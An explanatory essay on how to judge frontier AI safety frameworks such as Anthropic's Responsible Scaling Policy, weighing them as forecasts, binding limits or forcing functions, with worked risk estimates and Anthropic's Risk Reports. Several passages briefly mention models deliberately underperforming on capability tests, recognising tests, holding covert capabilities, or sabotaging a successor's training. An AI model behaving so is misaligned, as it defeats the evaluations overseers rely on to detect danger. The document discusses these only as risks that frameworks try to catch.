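# Judging frontier AI safety frameworks: by their predictions, their limits, or the deliberation they force

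## What AI safety frameworks are and three ways to judge them

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Examples of frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Since January 2026, the law in some places has required the largest developers to have one.

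There is less agreement on how to tell whether a framework works. One test is whether its predictions about dangerous AI came true. Another is whether it ever stopped the company from doing something. A third is whether it made people inside the company do work and answer questions that they would otherwise have put off. A single rule can do well on one test and badly on another.

### What a framework contains

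METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists nine recurring elements, but only three appear in all twelve frameworks: measures against misuse of a released model, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy.

A framework usually starts from threat models, which are plausible pathways from an AI model to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research at a human expert's level. Some companies add others. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and the start-up Magic includes models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help.

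For each threat, the company then describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks have these. Most are verbal descriptions, and the wording varies considerably. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP that METR compared, the lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for extra expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could plausibly cross OpenAI's threshold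 but not Anthropic's, because OpenAI's concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it.

The company assesses a model by running evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much novices benefited from access to the model, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Seven of the frameworks include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters because a model will look safer than it is if testers prompt it badly.

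The safeguards fall into two groups. One protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's controls. The other limits what users can do with the released model, such as with filters that block dangerous requests. Nine frameworks also set conditions for halting a release if the safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

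Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes lack clear decision authority and independent audits.

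Companies also revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five of them date from 2026. Any claim about what "the RSP" requires therefore needs to specify the date it applies to.

### Where frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the approach. Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. The company placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, described ASL-3 in some detail, and promised to define ASL-4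 before training any ASL-3 model. It acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with biosafety, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs covered systems that nobody had yet built.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework; four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

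Legislators have since turned the practice into a duty for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek (McGuireWoods, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a similar duty from 1 January 2027 for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The state has already opened registration, and its attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported in November 2026. In the European Union, companies can sign a Code of Practice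 as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories write a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one their model has not yet reached. The framework must also describe who is responsible for overseeing and managing risk, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

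Both state laws leave the choice of thresholds to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, SB 53 relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. Both states can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so the company writes much of the standard that the state enforces against it. California may change this. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards itself. For now, a company can comply fully with a weak framework, and the laws do not settle what makes a framework good.

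### One rule, read three ways

Many of the rules in these documents are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. One example is Anthropic's 2023 rule on catastrophic misuse, which it planned to apply first to biological weapons. If a model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks, the rule required the ASL-3 set of safeguards. Anthropic had to have protections against theft in place before it trained such a model, and protections against misuse before it released one. If the safeguards were not ready, the company promised to pause training or delay release. It dropped the pause commitment in 2026.

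Read as a forecast, this rule predicts that help with weapons becomes dangerous at a recognisable level of ability, that tests can show when a model has reached that level, and that the ASL-3 safeguards will then be enough. Any of these predictions could be wrong. For example, the tests might be inconclusive, or a determined user might get around the filters. Someone judging the rule as a forecast would compare its predictions with what later happened.

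Viewed as a binding limit, the rule restricts what the company may do. Whether the threshold is exactly right matters less here than whether the company obeys the rule when doing so is against its interests. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". Evidence that they bind would be a case in which the company wanted to release a model but delayed it because the safeguards were not ready. It also matters how easily the company can rewrite the rule, and whether anyone outside the company can penalise a breach.

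A forcing function is a rule or public target that makes an organisation do work or face a question it might otherwise put off. Judged as a forcing function, the biology rule could be worth having even with a badly drawn threshold, provided that it got engineers to start on the safeguards early and made the people who wanted to release a model defend their reasoning. Anthropic (2026) lists "an internal forcing function" first among the ways it had hoped the RSP would work, and Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, defends frameworks largely on these grounds.

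The biology rule shows how much the readings can differ. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after it published the policy. It did so as a precaution, without having established that the threshold had been reached. In its 2026 review, the company reported that the threshold was far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

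On that account, the rule did poorly as a forecast, at least in assuming that tests would show when a model had crossed the threshold. It did much better at getting work done. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The rule is hard to judge as a limit because the company says it could put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so this episode is little evidence of what it would have done had they been late or very expensive. All of this is the company's own assessment, and it has an interest in reporting that its policy led to better safeguards. Its admission about the threshold is easier to believe, because it weakens the case for the policy the company had been promoting.

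A company could also correctly predict that its next model will cross the biology threshold, then loosen the rule a week before launch, so that the limit fails even though the forecast was right. Or it could set a threshold far too low and, because the rule requires it, hold back a harmless model for three months. The limit would then have held, but it would have been based on a bad forecast.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word. This vagueness is a serious fault if a framework is judged as a forecast, and probably a worse one if it is judged as a limit. It matters less if the framework is judged by the deliberation it forces, because a vague rule can still start an argument inside a company, although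 it gives the more cautious side less to point to.

### Forced work and forced deliberation

A safety framework can act as a forcing function in two ways, and each needs separate evidence. A rule can force work, meaning that someone builds a safeguard, a security system or a better test. It can also force deliberation, meaning that people examine a decision before it is final, and evidence and objections can change the outcome.

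Anthropic built its classifiers to meet a standard, so they are evidence that the standard forced the company to do work. They do not show that anyone seriously questioned whether to release the model or whether the standard was the right one, because a good engineering team can build a filter to specification without discussing either question.

Deliberation can also happen without producing anything new. Suppose a review group spends two weeks on unclear test results. A biosecurity specialist argues that the model has crossed the threshold, the others answer the objection in detail, and the group decides that the existing safeguards are enough. This is real deliberation if the specialist could have changed the decision, but an outsider counting new safeguards would find none.

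Anthropic's 2026 revision has separate documents for setting targets and for deliberation. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets the targets. It is a public list of safety goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments but promises to grade itself on. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds weaknesses better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are closer to deliberation. In them the company has to explain how its models' abilities, the possible threats and the current safeguards fit together, and how much risk remains overall. Outside experts must review the reasoning in some circumstances, although none of the company's models yet required this when the policy came out in February.

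Still, a published explanation is weak evidence of deliberation, because staff can write one after they have made up their minds. New York's RAISE Act requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, so the public may see the reasons only after the change has been made. Having to publish reasons may well make people more careful beforehand, but showing that it did would require evidence from before the decision, such as a dated objection that led the company to add a test or postpone a launch.

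## The case for judging frameworks by their predictions

An if-then commitment, which ties safeguard Y to ability X, protects people only if four predictions come true:

- Serious danger begins at X, not at a lower level of ability or with some other ability.
- Tests will detect X when a model reaches it.
- Safeguard Y will be enough to keep the remaining risk acceptable.
- Y will be ready by the time a model can do X.

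The case for judging frameworks by their predictions is that nothing else about a framework can make up for a wrong one. If a model becomes dangerous well below the threshold at which the framework requires safeguards, it will reach the public without them, even if the company follows the framework exactly and its staff debate every release in good faith. A strict limit in the wrong place may even do harm, because people will trust it.

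Small chances of error also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the four predictions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the rule would fail about one time in three. If a company writes only that the safeguard must be in place, readers cannot tell whether the company is 66% or 99% confident that the rule will work.

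### How each prediction could fail

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, looked for estimates of this kind in five companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, but they speak only for themselves. In their view, a company should estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, to detect it, or to provide adequate safeguards, and then estimate the remaining risk. They found that none of the five companies had set out a process for putting probabilities on any of this.

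Google DeepMind set its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. Collman and colleagues reply that there may be no such minimal set. Practical knowledge of biology, an ability to learn any new skill, and skill at long-term planning and delegation might each be enough to help someone engineer a pathogen. A company that tested only for knowledge of biology would then miss a model that was dangerous for one of the other reasons. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that this does not justify the omission, though a well-supported claim that the risk was below some stated percentage would have.

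Tests can miss dangerous abilities because they show only the least that a model can do. Even if testers prompt it well, users may later find better techniques, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run tests at least every time a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute measures how much computing power and better algorithms have gone into a model. Collman and colleagues point out that this schedule assumes no dangerous ability will appear after a smaller increase. OpenAI also had a way to investigate and overrule false alarms, but it had no way to notice a danger that its tests had missed.

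They argue that safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) tend to fail within days or even minutes of a model's release. They also note that Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training, then later removed that promise, while still committing at that time to pause if necessary. A company that has budgeted for a delay can more easily wait if its safeguards take longer than it predicted.

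Some of these predictions are hard to see because of how companies word them. Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues inserted the words "we assess to" before "pose", since the company can apply the safeguards only to models it has correctly identified as dangerous. The edit turns what looked like a statement about models into one about the company's judgment, which could be wrong.

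Collman and colleagues believe that extinction-level disasters from frontier research are very likely, and they expect that honest estimates would show the companies' work to be reckless. Readers can accept the criticism without sharing that belief. A harder problem is that they want companies' estimates to include dangers nobody has thought of. Leaving a margin for surprises is reasonable, but it is not clear how anyone could check whether it was the right size.

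### Starting from acceptable harm

Critics who knew risk management from other industries raised a related objection soon after Anthropic published the first RSP in 2023. In those industries, regulators or companies first decide how much harm is acceptable and then work out what engineers must achieve. The AI companies instead began with a worrying ability. Anthropic's 2025 weapons threshold, for example, concerned models that could help people with something like a science degree. It is hard to say whether that is the right line without a limit on the harm itself. If a model could help only one science graduate in ten, nobody could say whether the danger was acceptable.

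Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. One of their examples is a rule against raising the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They distinguish this from a capability threshold and from a compute threshold, which concerns the computation used to train a model. They consider risk thresholds more principled because these refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. However, it is much harder to tell whether a model has crossed one.

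Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, show how a company could turn such a limit into everyday rules. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. The company first sets a risk tolerance, ideally as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity over a given period. Where severity is hard to measure, the company can instead limit the probability of a specified event. In their example, it accepts at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

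The company then chooses two things it can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often they contain a model in tests. Each combination of risk tolerance and level of danger requires a minimum level of safeguards to keep the risk within the tolerance. If the company cannot reach that level, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development. It can do most of the preparation before the final training run, including predicting which safeguards it will need, leaving only the measurements and a search for new dangers for afterwards.

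This is still a set of if-then commitments, but the company now has to explain why each condition calls for the response it triggers. To choose the hacking tasks, for example, it might ask experts which ones a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. The experts could be wrong, but other people would know what they had assumed.

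Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The agency requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. By July 2026 companies had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

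### A worked estimate

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of any real risk. Suppose that people make 100 attempts a year to carry out a biological attack. Without AI, each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. A new model would raise this to 0.05%. Each successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The extra expected deaths per year are:

number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

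This gives 100 × 0.04% × 10,000 = 400 extra deaths a year. With 10 attempts a year instead of 100, the estimate is 40. A company that had set a limit of 100 extra deaths a year would be over it in the first case and within it in the second, even though the model is the same. The estimate reaches the limit at 25 attempts a year.

Tests of the model might help estimate how much it raises the chance of success, but police and intelligence agencies would have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack. The model might also affect that number. If it encouraged enough people to raise attempts from 10 to 30 a year, there would be 140 extra deaths and the company would be over its limit after all.

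The expected toll of 400 deaths a year is an average. In most years nobody would die, and in a rare year 10,000 people would. With 100 attempts a year, the annual chance of at least one success would be about 5% with the model and 1% without it. A decade without a successful attack would therefore be about 61% likely with the model and 90% likely without it. Such a decade would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, and no company can wait that long before deciding on a release.

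Researchers have begun to make estimates this way, mostly for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps that lead from a scenario to a claim such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine models. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage they do. The estimates come partly from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

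In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post explaining the project, one reader argued that telling cybersecurity experts what a model can do and asking them directly for the expected damage would be more accurate than breaking an attack into steps. That may be true, especially if errors build up over many steps. But breaking the attack into steps lets two experts who disagree about the total find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the chance of success.

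For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts about AI models that can create computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine. If such models were widely available, the experts' median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold. These figures are highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence behind the answers was patchy. The experts also disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most, so even a good risk estimate may leave a company unsure what to do.

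### Dates and scores

A forecast is much easier to judge if it has a date. The text of the EU Code of Practice, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

A company can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. It must justify the estimate, explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and use its best efforts to gather information relevant to these timelines after it releases a model. In its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, METR explains that a company estimates these dates so that it can deploy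 the right safeguards in time.

When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, the Code also requires it to leave a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that had repeatedly underestimated its models would therefore have a reason to be more cautious with the next one. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and record how and why they change it, so officials could compare this year's dates with last year's. The Code is less demanding about harm, since companies must estimate its probability and severity but can use a word such as "moderate". Even so, Siméon Campos of SaferAI praised the Code in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, for focusing on outcomes and covering the whole cycle of risk management.

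One simple way to score a dated forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a company forecasts an 80% chance that its best model will cross a biology threshold by the end of the year, and the model does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A 20% forecast would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that did worse than someone who made no attempt to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

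The score also rewards honesty. Suppose the company believes the chance is 80% but publishes 20% to reassure the public. By its own belief, it should expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. If it had published 80%, it could have expected a better score of 0.16. A company therefore cannot improve its expected record by playing down a danger it believes in, though this matters only if someone keeps the scores and the company cares about them.

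The score of a single forecast shows very little, since unlikely events sometimes happen. A useful record would need dozens of forecasts, and someone would have to decide whether each event had happened. That could be difficult because many current thresholds are vague. Anthropic could not establish whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 biology threshold, so a forecast of when they would cross it would have had no clear score.

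Forecasts of harm are also hard to score, because a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If a company forecasts an attack, strengthens its safeguards, and sees no attack, the forecast will score badly even though it was useful. It makes more sense to score predictions about the steps that would come before harm. For example, a company could forecast its next model's score on a particular test, the chance that outside testers will get past a filter within a week, or the date a security upgrade will be finished. These questions have answers within months, and together they cover much of the assumptions behind an if-then commitment.

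### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Many people in the industry doubt that anyone can estimate these risks well enough to base decisions on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how hard it is to set any kind of threshold while AI is changing quickly and understanding of its risks is at an early stage. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* summarises further difficulties that experts raised at the summit. There are few past incidents to learn from, and people use the same model for a huge range of purposes. An aircraft has a much narrower use, and regulators have decades of records of aircraft failures.

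Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing its thresholds. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI similarly expects its first estimates to be imperfect, like those in WASH-1400, an early US study of reactor safety, and hopes that specific disagreements will lead to better ones. This is a reasonable argument for starting to make estimates, but it does not show that the current ones are good enough to decide whether to release a model. Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves one at a time, but nobody can run a test to find out how many people will attempt a biological attack.

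A better reply is that leaving out the numbers does not remove the uncertainty. A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it has written down an estimate. Koessler and colleagues note that companies already make these decisions implicitly, and Campos and colleagues add that outsiders usually cannot see what level of risk a company has accepted. In the invented example above, an executive who calls the risk "low" is assuming something about the number of attempts. If the company publishes the calculation, a critic can see that the judgment depends on whether that number is above 25, and can ask for evidence. Collman and colleagues argue for quantifying uncertainty, even with a guess, and then updating the number.

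But if the answer depends on a guess, a company that wants to launch can guess 10 attempts and report that it is within its limit. A precise figure may then reassure people more than the word "low" would. Participants at the summit also warned that numerical limits can hide value judgments, such as how many deaths are acceptable and who should decide. Publishing the inputs helps only if someone outside the company has the knowledge and standing to challenge them.

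Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In the invented example, a limit of 100 extra deaths a year with 100 attempts allows an attacker's chance of success to rise from 0.01% to 0.02%. With 10 attempts, it could rise to 0.11%. A cautious company that did not know how many attempts to expect would choose the lower figure and strengthen its safeguards once a model doubled an attacker's chance of success. It would then ask biologists which test results would indicate a doubling, and write those results into its framework.

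This helps because the company makes the uncertain estimate in advance, when it has less reason to bias it. Shortly before a launch, staff would look at test results and could not choose a new number of attempts. The biologists could still be wrong about what the results mean, and participants at the summit saw this translation between risk and ability as a difficulty. The EU Code allows a similar arrangement. Companies must define their tiers in terms of abilities, may add risk estimates, and must justify how using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

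## The case for judging frameworks by the deliberation they force

Writing test results into a framework in advance helps only if someone can foresee which results will matter. Anthropic's trouble with the biology threshold suggests that this is hard even two years ahead. So a company will often face evidence that it did not anticipate when it wrote its framework. Safety will depend on how carefully its staff examine that evidence, and on how much work they have already done on safeguards. On this view, a good framework improves both.

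Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest version of this argument in a blog post on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he was defending his own work. He had helped METR develop and promote the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. The next month he began pushing for a rewrite, which he then led. He saw from inside the company how the policy affected decisions, so his account is unusually detailed, but outsiders cannot check most of it.

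### Goals that did not need ironclad promises

Karnofsky had three goals for these policies in 2023. The first was to create forcing functions. If a company has said publicly that a model with certain abilities needs certain safeguards, it will try hard to have them ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. He also wanted to give lawmakers something to build on, since it is easier to require a safeguard that many companies already use. Finally, he hoped companies would connect their test results to specific threats, so that people could agree more easily on whether models were becoming dangerous.

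He argues that none of this required ironclad promises. Embarrassment can motivate a company that is free to change its policy, and lawmakers can copy a common practice whether or not anyone promised to continue it. He never counted on frameworks to bring about a long voluntary pause in AI development. METR's original proposal suggested an exception for a company that saw unacceptable risks in its competitors' work and had run out of other ways to prevent them. The company could continue development, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that this development was no longer safe.

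Anthropic's official account of how the RSP was supposed to work is similar. Besides the internal forcing function, Anthropic hoped that other companies would compete to adopt good policies, that a model reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade companies and governments to act, and that governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company. Anthropic counts the spread of the idea to other companies and lawmakers as a success. But it mostly failed to build agreement about the risks, partly because its test results were ambiguous, and governments have moved slowly.

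Anthropic writes that the RSP was supposed to make safeguards a requirement for training and launching new models, but Karnofsky thinks that a public goal and the prospect of embarrassment can provide most of the pressure to build safeguards without such a requirement. Both cite the ASL-3 safeguards as a success, but Anthropic built them while it had a public goal and a pause commitment, so this example can't show whether the requirement was needed.

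### From a public goal to a changed decision

Karnofsky's main example is the effort to make Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks that would extract help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers can invent a good filter, but many other people have to cooperate. Engineers must fit it into the systems that serve customers and keep it cheap to run. Other staff handle complaints about harmless requests it blocks, decide which customers may have exemptions, and make sure partners who offer the models on their own platforms use the same filter. These people have different managers and priorities, and they disagree about what is dangerous. If only some of them treat the problem as important, the protection will be weak.

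A public goal changes this. Once leaders announce it, everyone in the company knows about it and knows that their colleagues do too. Colleagues then object when someone wants to do something that would endanger the goal, or neglects work that it needs. If they cannot agree, they can take the dispute to someone more senior. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the RSP, met regularly with many departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the protections.

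Suppose a sales manager wants to exempt a large customer from the filter. If the company has publicly set a goal of maintaining this protection, an engineer who objects can cite that goal instead of offering only a personal opinion about the risk. The manager then has to explain why the exemption is compatible with the goal.

Most of this concerns forced work rather than forced deliberation, because people could do all of the work without asking whether its goal was the right one. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved jailbreak resistance on these topics without something very like the RSP, but he is unsure whether it deserved all the effort it received.

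Karnofsky's evidence about deliberation comes from a safeguards report he worked on. Anthropic wrote it to explain to its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The authors had to bring together information from many parts of the company, and he says this gave them a much better idea of where the protections were still weakest and which parts of the argument the conclusion depended on most.

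The report affected discussions after the company published it. When staff considered granting exemptions or changing how the filters worked, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky likes this because it discourages changes that increase risk but still allows those that people can justify.

This is better evidence than a published explanation alone, because the need to give reasons came up before the decisions were final. But Karnofsky does not describe a particular exemption the company refused, or a filter it kept, because of such a discussion. The prospect of explaining changes could also discourage safe ones that are hard to explain in public, and a risky change may be easy to leave out of the explanation.

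### Why an impossible target can distort judgment

Karnofsky concludes that a good target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that reaching it would still be worthwhile if circumstances or priorities changed. He thinks the jailbreak target was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. The ASL-3 security standard was less successful. Some staff thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, which he thinks made it achievable but not very ambitious. He also worries that the focus on weight theft drew attention away from many small, ordinary security improvements.

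The next targets looked impossible to meet. Most people at the company understood the old RSP to require protection against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough, and its leaders thought models might well reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without a pause or near-pause, possibly lasting years. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon, and the work lacked the urgency that had helped with ASL-3.

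He says the prospect also put pressure on risk assessment, because Anthropic's own policy would require a very costly slowdown if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But people who know that one conclusion would badly damage their employer have a reason to prefer the other, and the temptation is greatest when the evidence is unclear.

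Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. That subjectivity gave pressure room to influence the assessors, though this does not show that it affected the decision.

The strongest argument for deliberation over strict rules is that a limit with severe consequences can make people less honest about whether they have reached it. Karnofsky expects more candid reports if the people writing them only have to describe the risk, whatever it is, rather than defend a claim that the company has met a standard.

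However, achievable targets may not make the risk low. The old RSP's targets were based on what would do so. Under Karnofsky's approach, the company chooses the feasible measures that would reduce the risk most for the effort involved. It could meet every target and still far exceed the kind of limit on expected harm that risk-management researchers want. Karnofsky accepts this. He does not believe voluntary frameworks can bring the risk down to a very low level, and he wants them to reduce it as much as they can.

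### Risk Reports

In Karnofsky's view, the old RSP used one list of thresholds and safeguards for three different jobs: recommending what the whole industry should do, assessing risk in public, and getting Anthropic's staff to build things. Version 3.0 split these jobs between a section of recommendations, the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, respectively. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps this structure in version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December.

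Each Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required each report to cover the public models available on the day it was published. Reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. Under the current text, these are models that the company judges could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An internal model could do serious damage even if no customer ever had access to it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

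Anthropic must assess the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the overall risk. It must also review noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, decisions to start using new models internally, and Roadmap goals it changed or missed. These requirements give a formal basis to the remark Karnofsky kept hearing about exemptions, because staff who weaken an important safeguard know that the company will have to account for it within months.

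Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) splits its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may be better at recognising tests than the company believes. A reader who disagrees can therefore say which claim is weak.

The policy has special rules for arguments about marginal risk. Anthropic might argue, for example, that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway. If its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, the company must still say so. If it judges that the risk from such systems across the industry is high, and uses marginal risk to help justify continuing, it must also set out what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected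 its conclusion, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

An argument about marginal risk can also change who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so people other than the executives can reject it.

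Before approval, the company's experts write a draft and ask for internal feedback on gaps and weak methods. The chief executive sees this feedback, and the board and the trust see it later. Version 3.0 said that "separate internal reviewers" would provide it. The current version drops that phrase and says only that Anthropic will solicit comprehensive feedback. The older wording was better for deliberation because it required someone who had no part in writing the report to look for mistakes.

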